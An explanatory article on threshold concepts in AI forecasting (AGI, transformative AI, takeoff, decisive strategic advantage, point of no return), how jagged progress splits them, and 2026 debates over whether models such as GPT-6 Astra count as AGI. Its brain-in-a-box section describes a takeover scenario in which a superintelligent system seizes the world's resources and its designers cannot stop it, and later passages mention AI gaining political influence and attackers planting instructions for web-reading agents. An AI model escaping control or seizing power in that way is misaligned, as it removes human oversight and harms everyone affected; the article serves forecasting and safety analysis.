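# AGI, Takeoff and Related Concepts Under Gradual, Uneven AI Progress

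## The concepts and the scenario that first joined them

Artificial general intelligence, transformative AI, takeoff, decisive strategic advantage and the point of no return are terms for thresholds in the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, forecasters and grant-makers use them to say when AI will be powerful enough to remake society, or when preparations for it must be complete. Many early writers expected AI to cross all five thresholds within a few months, so it hardly mattered which one a forecast referred to. The choice matters more if AI improves gradually, and faster at some tasks than at others.

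### The five terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental work. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks, but the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularized it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says that he needed a book title around 2002 and that Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested the phrase. Goertzel wanted a name for broad, human-level ability that didn't dismiss existing systems as "weak AI", since the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, was strong at chess. He conceded that no real intelligence will be totally general. Definitions still differ on how broad, capable and autonomous an AGI has to be.

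Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that brings about a change in society comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the term for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that was about to make AI risk a priority and wanted to judge AI by its impact. Karnofsky deliberately made the term broader than AGI, so a system that sped up science dramatically but lacked most human abilities could qualify.

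Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability, or modest impact, to far greater ability or impact. The word was in use by late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about "hard takeoff", or "foom", in the blog posts that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They disagreed about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) then sorted takeoffs by length, which affects which responses are feasible. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading guide to his chapter, defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

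Bostrom also gave the first explicit definition of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chose to. He used it to ask whether a single AI project could get so far ahead that no rival could restrain it. In the online discussion of that chapter, which Grace (2014) hosted as *Superintelligence 7*, readers applied the definition to the Spanish conquests in the Americas and the American atomic monopoly after 1945, but disagreed about whether either qualified.

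The point of no return (PONR) is the time after which people trying to reduce AI risk have lost most of their ability to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo proposed the concept in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, with career planning in mind. A plan that takes ten years to have an effect is of little use if the chance to influence events ends in five, whether or not any AI holds political power by then.

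### A brain in a box

The scenario that links all five terms is older than two of them, TAI and PONR. Ben Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, traced it mainly to Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book, and noted that I. J. Good, David Chalmers and Stuart Russell had stated similar concerns more briefly. It is usually called "brain in a box". In the typical version, which Steven Byrnes (2025) describes in *Foom & Doom 1*, a small team builds a system that, using very little computing power, goes from unimpressive to superintelligent (far better than people at nearly everything) within days, weeks or maybe months.

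The scenario begins with a long period in which little seems to change. Bostrom compared AI with brain emulation, the copying of a brain in software. Researchers working on emulation would pass a visible milestone when they emulated an insect, and could estimate the remaining distance from there. AI might have no such milestone, and he gave several reasons why it could stay unimpressive until very late. Programmers might lack one key insight, and finding it could take AI from below human level to far above it. Or a system might combine a general reasoner with specialised problem-solvers and always use the better answer, so nobody would notice the general reasoner improving until it overtook the specialised ones. He also quoted Yudkowsky, who argued that people put the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, though the two are almost neighbours on a scale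 that includes mice and chimpanzees. A steadily improving AI would look dumb until it neared human level, and then pass both in about a month. A comment under Grace's reading guide fairly objects that the last two reasons explain why people might overlook progress but don't show that progress would be quick.

Takeoff starts when the system reaches the human baseline. Bostrom described what follows with a schematic equation:

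Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to rise once a machine reached roughly human ability, because such a machine would attract money and researchers. Recalcitrance might well fall. If the first such program ran on a PC, its owners could scale it up thousands of times for a million dollars. If it read as well as a ten-year-old but at machine speed, it could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks.

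The system then reaches what Bostrom called the crossover, the level beyond which it supplies most of the effort to improve itself. If its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, O = cI, and recalcitrance R stays constant, then dI/dt = (c/R)I, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of (R/c) ln 2. Bostrom thought this time could be seconds in some scenarios, if the growth came from better algorithms or from hardware and text that already existed. Growth that required new factories would be slower.

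By the end of the scenario, one system is more capable than anything else in existence. In the version Garfinkel summarises, researchers then give it a simple goal, such as making paperclips. It takes control of the world's resources to pursue that goal, and its designers cannot stop it. If the system obeys its owner instead, the owner gains that control. Garfinkel elsewhere divides the scenario into a jump to AGI, which he calls "sudden emergence", and very rapid improvement afterwards, which he calls the "explosive aftermath".

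Bostrom presented much of this as merely possible. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. Grace rewrote his argument as ten steps and had to add several premises that the chapter leaves unstated. She did not think the resulting argument held. She thought the most disputable step was the claim that, once AI reaches human level, either growth becomes explosive before the crossover or the crossover is already close.

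### Why the five dates fall together

AGI arrives on the day the system reaches the human baseline, because the system then has the whole range of human skills and no earlier system came close. Takeoff, as Bostrom defines it, begins the same day. TAI follows within weeks. Weaker AI has changed little, so the first AI to have an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution must be this system or an improved version of it.

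Whether a lead gives a project a DSA depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose two projects follow the same growth curve and one is thirty days ahead. If capability doubles every day, the leader is 2^30, or roughly a billion, times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every year, the leader is only about 6 per cent more capable. In Grace's 2014 discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output.

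Up to day zero, people worried about AI can still influence how the team builds the system, if they know it exists. A few weeks later, nobody can stop it. The point of no return (PONR) therefore lies in those weeks, or shortly before them, when the design is settled and too little time remains to change it.

Joint arrival is the assumption that AI crosses the different thresholds at about the same time. It holds in this scenario because one system acquires all the skills together and goes from human level to control in a short time. A forecast of any one threshold is therefore good enough as a forecast of the other four.

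### Smooth expansion and AI services

Garfinkel's alternative, smooth expansion, drops the first feature. AI systems gain abilities a few at a time and keep improving at the ones they already have. The dates on which AI first matches people at each task are nearly identical in the brain-in-a-box story, but in smooth expansion they are spread over years or decades. The first system able to do everything a person can do appears only at the last of these dates. By then AI has improved so much at the other tasks that this system already far exceeds people at most of them, so no machine is ever merely equal to a person across all tasks.

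Chess shows how wide the gaps can be. A participant in Grace's discussion mentioned a 2014 match in which the program Stockfish beat a grandmaster 3.5 to 0.5, even though he had help from an older chess program. At the time, no program could hold an ordinary conversation for long.

Smooth expansion also removes some of the unread text that was supposed to drive Bostrom's takeoff. A commenter on Grace's guide asked why a human-level system that reads very fast would not have read most of the internet already, while it was still a worse system learning to read. Language models have since developed much as the commenter suggested. Their makers trained them on a large part of the web long before the models could match people at most work, so reaching the human baseline would not give them a large store of unread text to learn from.

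K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) also dropped the assumption of a single system. Earlier studies, he wrote, had imagined advanced AI as a mind inside a rational agent with its own goals, but the AI people were building was quite unlike a mind. He proposed studying how developers produce AI systems and how those systems provide services by performing tasks. In his model, called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), many such systems together automate human work step by step, perhaps thoroughly in the end. AI research can itself be one of the services, so the model allows progress to speed up. General intelligence is then a property of the whole collection. Agents that pursue goals are one product among others, and nobody has to build an artificial person with general abilities first.

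Readers of Drexler's report tended to picture one narrow model for each job in the economy. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It acknowledges that Drexler may not have intended the narrow picture. Drexler restated CAIS for the age of large language models in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, which emphasises systems that people compose from such models.

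### Gradual, slow and uneven

People often call these alternatives "slow takeoff", but that label covers several different ideas. A discontinuity, or jump above trend, is a break from the earlier curve, either in capability or in the rate at which capability grows. Bostrom's diagram has two breaks in the growth rate, one at the human baseline and one at the crossover. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* contrasts gradual and discontinuous progress using the history of weapons and flight. Guns were at first worse than crossbows and improved over centuries through many small inventions. Powered flight came suddenly, partly because few people were working on it and partly because there is little middle ground between failing to fly and flying. Nuclear weapons needed several breakthroughs at once before they worked at all.

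The rate of progress is how steep the curve is, whether or not the curve has breaks. Christiano expects AI to improve without a jump, and gives the example of a world in which AI first raises economic growth to 50 per cent and then, some years later, to 100 per cent. That progress would be fast but gradual, in the sense that there are no large jumps above the earlier trend.

The arrival date of AGI is a third question, because it depends on how far away AGI is as well as how fast capability grows. A threshold ten doublings of capability away takes ten years to reach if capability doubles every year, but a threshold one doubling away takes only five years even if capability doubles every five years. Gradual progress can also make AGI arrive sooner. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that on the gradual path, partly capable AI speeds up research before AI reaches the human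 baseline, so AI reaches that baseline earlier than on Bostrom's curve, other things being equal.

Unevenness across skills, or jaggedness, is independent of all three. A jagged system is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others that seem no harder. Progress could be gradual and even, with all skills improving together, or very fast in a single skill. In 2017, Yudkowsky remarked on how quickly AI had improved at the board game Go without anything he would call a self-improving "seed AI". Those gains in Go did not bring similar gains across the rest of human abilities.

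| Scenario | Jump above trend | Rate of progress | Calendar time | Unevenness across skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes, around human level | Extremely high after the jump | Days to months from human level to superintelligence | Low |
| Smooth expansion | None needed | Unspecified | Unspecified | High |
| Comprehensive AI services | None needed | Can rise as AI research becomes automatic | Unspecified | High between services |

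Smooth expansion could take four years or forty. Either way, AI would surpass people at different tasks in different years, but people would have far less time to notice if the expansion took four.

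## What it means for a concept to come apart

If AI surpasses people at different tasks in different years, a term such as "AGI" may no longer refer to a single date. The term may be vague, meaning it has one threshold with no exact location, or split, meaning several thresholds share the name. People often mistake splitting for vagueness and hope that a more exact cutoff will fix the problem.

"Rich" is a vague word. Some people are neither clearly rich nor clearly not, but anyone who knows what two people own can say which is richer, and moving the cutoff from one million dollars to two doesn't change the answer. "Rich" becomes split once income counts as well as wealth. A farmer with valuable land and hardly any income is richer than a surgeon with a high salary and large debts if wealth is what matters, and poorer if income is. Choosing a cutoff doesn't settle who is richer, because someone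 first has to decide whether it applies to wealth or income. A ranking that reverses depending on the measure is a good sign that a word is split. A word can also be both split and vague, since the cutoff for each measure may itself be vague.

### Two quantities called mass

The philosopher Hartry Field worked out a well-known case from physics in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newton's physics has one quantity called mass. Einstein's special relativity has two that do its work. Rest mass, which Field calls proper mass, is the same however fast a body moves. Relativistic mass grows with speed:

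relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. Relativistic mass is also the body's momentum divided by its velocity. Field asked which of the two Newton's word "mass" referred to. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), he concluded that there is no determinate fact of the matter and that the word partially referred to both.

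Newtonian physicists believed that momentum is mass times velocity and that a body's mass does not depend on its speed. The first belief is true only of relativistic mass and the second only of rest mass, so no single quantity makes both true. A claim about mass lacks a definite truth value only if it is true on one of these readings and false on the other. Many everyday claims are true on both readings, and so are simply true. For example, a loaded cart has more mass than an identical empty cart standing beside it, whichever mass is meant.

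Newton had no way to notice the difference between rest mass and relativistic mass. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, and at that speed the two differ by roughly one part in 200 million. At 87 per cent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is twice rest mass.

Field's later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* applies the same idea to "heavier than" as people used it before Newton, when nobody distinguished mass from weight. They used it almost entirely for objects on the Earth's surface, where mass and weight are almost perfectly proportional. But a 30-kilogram rock on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, has three times the mass and about half the weight of a 10-kilogram rock on Earth. On Field's account, there is no fact about which rock is heavier in the old sense. He also points out that a term can split more than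 once, since Newton in effect divided "heavier" and Einstein then divided "more massive".

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that an imprecise definition is harmless as long as every way of making it precise picks out the same thing. It becomes a problem when a discovery shows that they pick out different things, as happened when biologists found that several kinds of DNA segment fit the agreed criteria for a gene. Scientists then have to tighten the definition, and Papineau doubts that the facts favour one choice over another. Scientists once wrongly took both caloric (the supposed substance of heat) and electricity to be fluids, yet they dropped the word "caloric" and kept "electricity". Physicists now usually reserve "mass" for rest mass, but on this view that is a decision about wording and doesn't show what Newton meant.

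A loose description still identifies the right thing when the alternatives are far apart. *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017) gives the example of a bag of coins that weigh about 5 grams each. If the coins weigh 51 grams together, the bag must hold ten, since there can't be 10.2 coins. When the alternatives are close together, a small change in the description picks out something else. Definitions of AGI are close together, so replacing "most tasks" with "all tasks", or "match" with "exceed", changes the threshold for AGI.

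The comparison with physics is limited because rest mass and relativistic mass always differed for a moving body, even when nobody could measure the difference. The time between the thresholds for AGI depends on how AI improves, so "AGI" could work as a single concept if AI crosses them at about the same time, but not if it crosses them far apart.

### A cloud seen from a distance

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, called AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of a concept in 2026. The term covers many related definitions, which differ, for instance, over whether AI must match people or exceed them and whether physical tasks count. In the early 2000s every existing system was so far from meeting any of these definitions that the differences between them were hard to see, and the word was a handy contrast to narrow programs such as spam filters. Today's best systems meet some people's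 definitions and fall well short of others, which helps explain why serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 while others still put it a decade or more away.

Toner thinks AI meets some definitions of AGI before others because its progress is jagged. If AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. She now favors dropping the term AGI and naming specific milestones instead.

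Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replies to such complaints that a destination can be vague and still coherent. He gives the example of someone driving from Los Angeles to the Bay Area, who can head north for hours before it matters whether the trip ends in Oakland or San Jose.

*Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* makes a similar comparison with a holiday in New York and draws a bolder conclusion. Travellers who live far away easily agree to buy plane tickets, and start arguing about Brooklyn or Broadway only as the trip gets closer. By this analogy, disagreement over whether AGI has arrived suggests that it is very near. One commenter replied that people also disagree about what the Second Coming will look like, which is a fair objection to treating disagreement alone as evidence. The argument is stronger when the disagreement is recent and each side can point to a real system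 that meets one definition and fails another. This is roughly true of AGI, whereas Christians have disagreed about the Second Coming for centuries without a real case to argue over.

Both travel comparisons assume that all the possible destinations lie in the same direction, as Oakland and San Jose do from Los Angeles. But a driver going to "Portland" needs to know before leaving whether it is the one in Oregon or the one in Maine. AGI is like the Bay Area if the same research brings every version closer, and more like Portland if some versions depend on work that does little for the others.

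### The gap in years

To judge whether the gap between two AI thresholds matters, we need to convert it into time, as we do with the distance between two cities. San Francisco and San Jose are about fifty miles apart, or an hour's drive. That hour matters to someone with a dinner reservation but hardly at all to someone moving house.

Suppose that AI's ability lies on a single scale and rises by g units a year, and that the lowest and highest thresholds people call AGI are S units apart. AI crosses the highest S/g years after the lowest. The units and the numbers that follow are illustrative. If S is 6 and g is 2, the gap is three years. If g is 12, the gap is six months.

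The model also explains why the cloud of thresholds once looked like a single point. If AI is 60 units below the lowest threshold and gains 2 units a year, it reaches that threshold in 30 years and the highest in 33. Few forecasters would care about the difference. When AI is only 3 units below the lowest threshold, it is 1.5 years from reaching that one and 4.5 years from reaching the highest. The gap is still three years, but the later date is now three times as far off as the earlier one.

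Progress may also speed up partway. The table shows the number of months until AI, starting from zero, crosses each of four thresholds set 2 units apart. In the last column, the pace jumps after two years from 2 units a year to 12.

| Threshold | Steady 2 a year | Steady 12 a year | 2 a year, then 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 12 months | 2 months | 12 months |
| 4 units | 24 months | 4 months | 24 months |
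| 6 units | 36 months | 6 months | 26 months |
| 8 units | 48 months | 8 months | 28 months |

If progress accelerates, AI might cross the two lowest thresholds a year apart and the later ones at two-month intervals. It would then meet the less demanding definitions at widely separated times and the more demanding ones in quick succession. This pattern is likely if one of the middle thresholds is the ability to do AI research, because crossing it could speed up progress. If progress slowed instead, the gaps between later thresholds would be longer than those between earlier ones.

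A concept has come apart for a given decision when the gap between AI crossing the concept's lowest and highest thresholds is longer than the time that decision needs. Suppose a company needs three months to test a new model and a legislature needs two years to pass a law. If the gap is three years, both can start when AI crosses the lowest threshold and finish before it crosses the highest, so both need to know which threshold a forecast refers to. If the gap is six months, only the company needs to know. The legislature can't pass a law between the two dates, so it may as well treat them as one deadline.

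In practice nobody knows g in advance. If the legislature waits for the lowest threshold and the pace turns out to be 12 units a year, its law arrives eighteen months after the highest threshold. If the pace is 2, the law arrives a year before it. A legislature that can't tell which pace it faces has good reason to start before the lowest threshold, even if it thinks the slow pace is more likely.

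### Several skills at different speeds

With several skills, both the order of the thresholds and the gaps between them can change, whereas on a single scale only the gaps can. A skill that is d units below human level and improves by g units a year reaches human level in d/g years. The next table gives invented distances and speeds for four skills. Its last column adds 10 units a year to every skill's speed, as if better general training had raised them all.

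| Skill | Distance to human level | Gain per year | Time needed | Time needed with 10 more per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4 units | 8 units | 6 months | 3 months |
| Persuasion | 3 units | 3 units | 1 year | 3 months |
| Office administration | 6 units | 2 units | 3 years | 6 months |
| Laboratory work | 10 units | 1 unit | 10 years | 11 months |

Without the general gains, AI meets a definition that requires half of the skills after one year, one that covers only desk work after three years, and one that covers everything after ten. If better robots raised the gain in laboratory work from 1 unit a year to 5, AI would reach human level there after two years, sooner than in office administration.

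In the last column, programming still pulls ahead of laboratory work by 7 units a year, as it did without the general gains, so the system becomes just as jagged. But the time between the two thresholds falls from nine and a half years to about eight months. Evidence that AI is still uneven therefore does not by itself show that years will pass between one threshold and the next.

### Why jaggedness might last

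The word "jagged" comes from a study co-authored by Ethan Mollick. In her 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner illustrated it with 2024 models that could answer about half the questions on a PhD-level science test but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. Another example was Project Vend, in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, which was impressive, but it showed little interest in an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it sold metal objects at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost.

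Particular failures like these may soon disappear, but the causes Toner gives for unevenness are more durable. One is that some work is much easier to check than other work. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers over many attempts, and it works best where success is easy to measure. That is why models have improved so fast at mathematics and programming. Nobody knows for years whether a business strategy was right, and there is no obvious way to score even a plan for a child's summer camps, which takes no great intellect to make.

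It can also be difficult to get the relevant information to the model. A codebase is already text, but one of Toner's colleagues manages a research centre's finances through several awkward university websites, with partly outdated guidance. The job depends on knowing whom to ask for an exception and staying on good terms with them. A system built to do this job might be of little use at another university.

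Some settings also contain people who want the AI to fail. Military systems face such opponents, unlike a scientist's assistant, and so does any agent that reads the open web, where attackers can plant instructions for it. AI also lags further behind on physical work than on mental work, and the border between the two is unclear. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts for his equipment and rebuilds them when they don't quite work. A senior colleague could advise him over video, which would count as remote work, but that advice would draw on decades of handling equipment.

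### Why it might fade

The general training that produces foundation models is the main reason to expect more even progress, because it improves many skills together, as in the last column of the table. Toner considers a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, the clearest expression of this view. It plots computing power over time and labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. But the chart leaves out unevenness by giving each model a single age, so it can't show that unevenness will fade.

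The other reason is AI that does AI research. Once such a system exists, its owners could have it work on whatever AI still does badly. A related idea is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do everything a human remote worker does, so employers can use it without reorganising anything.

AI-run research would probably close some gaps much sooner than others. It could help a lot where a skill lags because nobody has found a good way to train it, as may be the case for work that is hard to check. It would help less where the missing knowledge is in the heads of university administrators, where each experiment needs a new part, or where attackers and defenders would both have the better AI. Toner grants that the people who expect jaggedness to fade might be right, and thinks AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things even if jaggedness lasts. But she doubts that a drop-in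 worker will arrive before less complete systems have already changed the world radically.

### Kokotajlo's fork

Kokotajlo's essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* is about gross world product (GWP), the world's total economic output, which forecasters often use to date TAI or measure takeoff. It contains a short argument that applies whether or not the strategically relevant AI skills arrive together.

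If the skills arrive together, something like the brain-in-a-box story becomes more likely. In that story, AI goes from doing nothing important to doing everything badly and expensively, and then to doing everything well and cheaply. Growth would probably pick up only after the PONR, too late to serve as a warning. If the skills arrive separately, those that speed up the economy may come before or after those that cause the PONR, so growth figures are a poor guide to when the PONR happens.

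Whether the skills arrive together or separately matters for more than GWP. If they arrive together, any of the five dates can serve as a deadline for preparations. If they arrive separately, forecasters have to specify which skill they mean, and people can try to influence the order. Toner argues that if progress is jagged, people who want AI to help with safety research or cyber defence should push those uses forward now, whereas if progress is even, it might make sense to wait for better models.

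Delays also affect the order, because skills take different amounts of time to have an effect. Suppose AI can automate factories in year 2, but building the factories takes four years. Suppose it can also win political influence in year 4 and needs only six months to do so. The economic skill arrives first, but its effect comes in year 6, after the political effect in the middle of year 4. Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects growth and the PONR to coincide has to show that the skills arrive at about the same time and have similar delays.

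That demand is reasonable, but it doesn't make growth figures useless. If the economic effects reliably came two years before the dangerous ones, faster growth would be an excellent warning even though the two never coincided. Kokotajlo calls his arguments inconclusive and allows that growth could speed up years before the point of no return, but he denies that anyone can count on it.

He also describes the fork as a matter of degree, and the degree can change over time. In the accelerating column of the first table, the early thresholds are a year apart and the later ones are two months apart. People who had learned from the early years to expect a year's notice would then get two months' notice.

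## What counts as AGI when abilities are uneven

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." He added that he personally thought "we're there". Soon afterwards Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

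OpenAI as a company was more careful. Android Authority reported that it wasn't officially calling Astra AGI, and Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". A Chinese article, 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), reports two more answers that OpenAI executives gave within about ten days. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but by the end of the year would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. Mark Chen, who leads research, thought the company was 80 per cent of the way to AGI.

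All three could be right if each had a different threshold in mind. According to Fortune (2026), Brockman thinks the AGI era could be said to start when AI can use a computer as a person does.

### What the definitions measure

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reviews nine definitions and credits this one with being measurable. But some things that take intelligence have no clear economic value, and a system that could do a job might never be given it, for legal or social reasons. The charter also doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues took the closure of OpenAI's robotics division in 2021 as a sign that it doesn't.

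They preferred to measure the range of mental tasks a system can do, and how well it does them. The two can vary separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford thought that generality was enough, and declared in 2023 that AGI was already here. Morris and colleagues wanted a minimum level of performance as well, and proposed five:

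| Level | Minimum performance on most mental tasks | Definition that roughly fits |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Most older definitions, such as Shane Legg's |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | OpenAI's charter |
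| Superhuman | Better than every person | Superintelligence |

On each task, the AI is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It divides mental ability into ten domains, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory that underlies most modern intelligence tests, and gives each domain 10 points. A system needs all 100 points to count as AGI. The score leaves out physical skill and the specialised know-how that people get paid for.

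François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, cares more about how a system gets its skills than about which skills it has. Toner quotes him defining AGI as a "system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data". A program that needed years of practice at each of a hundred games would not qualify, even if it played them all very well.

The most demanding definitions ask for everything a human mind can do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, turned a similar idea into a testing plan. They list ten faculties:

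- perception
- generation of speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning
- problem solving
- social cognition

Testers would give the same tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then calculate what share of the people the AI beats in each faculty. Cassio Pennachin and Goertzel had earlier described AGI as a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings", which no performance test could confirm.

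A jagged AI can meet a standard of "most tasks" while its worst skill keeps it from meeting one of "all tasks".

### One model, several verdicts

The AGI Society set Astra's results beside the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. These are some of the scores it lists:

| Test | What it measures | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out the goal and rules of unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |
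| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solving research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| AutomationBench | Automating business workflows | 41.4% |

Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize, which runs the test, used two different harnesses, the software wrapped around the model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves the model's reasoning state from one request to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page gives the higher score.

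Burnell and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. They recommend that testers evaluate the whole system, including its tools, because users never interact with the model alone. But then the intelligence testers attribute to a model depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The lower score seems fairer for comparing companies, but the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do, since few people would test a human player by taking away their notes between moves.

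Astra's strongest case for counting as AGI is under Chollet's definition, which is based on learning new skills. On 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, Astra used fewer actions than the median person in ARC Prize's human baseline. 虎嗅网 says that ARC Prize had expected machines to remain inefficient even once they could solve the games. Astra needed fewer actions partly because it invented a shorthand, close to algebra, for recording a game's state and planning moves.

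ARC Prize nevertheless warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI. Joscha Bach, one of the first researchers to describe their work as AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people while reading far less. On his view, Astra's efficiency inside a game matters less than the enormous amount of text it needed beforehand. The shorthand also disappears after use, so Astra can't build on it in the next task. Whether Astra meets Chollet's definition therefore depends on whether "efficiently" covers its training and whether a new skill has to last.

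**Paid work.** Astra probably fails the charter's test of outperforming people at most paid work. It scored only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, although the score alone doesn't show how well people would do at the same tasks. Reliability is a bigger obstacle, because few employers would accept a 50 per cent success rate from somebody working unsupervised. According to 虎嗅网, Astra could work independently for 12 hours at that rate, but for only 70 minutes if the rate had to be 80 per cent.

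Astra may well be a Competent AGI as Morris and colleagues at DeepMind define it. Its mathematics is far above the median of skilled adults, and it shows some of the self-knowledge they require, such as knowing when to ask for help. 虎嗅网 describes a test in which OpenAI asked for a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked silently for more than 13 minutes and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. But nobody can confirm Astra's level, because Morris and colleagues didn't specify which tasks count or what share a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent.

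**The well-educated adult.** Astra's most impressive result, solving research problems in mathematics, adds nothing to its score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. The scale gives 10 points for mathematics, which covers school subjects up to calculus, and GPT-5 already had all of them. Long-term memory storage is also worth 10 points, and GPT-5 had none. If Astra also fails to retain what it learns, it can't score more than 90 per cent.

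**All human abilities.** Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so high scores on well-known benchmarks can't establish that a system matches people across all ten faculties. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself and lacked a creative spark.

Agüera y Arcas's standard is the easiest for Astra to meet. He told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language", because a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. By that standard Astra is AGI, but so were its predecessors of three years earlier, so AGI was not new at the time of the September announcements.

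Some of the support for the claims about Astra also came from a different model's work. Within days of them, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society rightly counts this work as evidence of what OpenAI can build, not of what Astra can do. Most definitions of AGI require one system to have all the necessary abilities, even if a company has them spread across several.

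### "Almost" AGI

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, did define AGI when he reviewed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 two months later. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and he answers "almost" for Fable 5.2. This test leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

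Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, tested Fable in very different fields. From a single prompt, it turned a tiny USB keyboard into a game console and wrote six games for it, although he knew of no public instructions for doing so. He also asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about public works before they went out to bid. It read agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed in the plan.

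He stopped the experiment before Fable could run the business, because he feared it would take customers' money and give them poor value. He wrote that if AGI means an AI that can consistently run a company by itself, "we are likely not there yet". So the model was almost AGI by his definition, but probably fell short of a definition closer to the one in OpenAI's charter.

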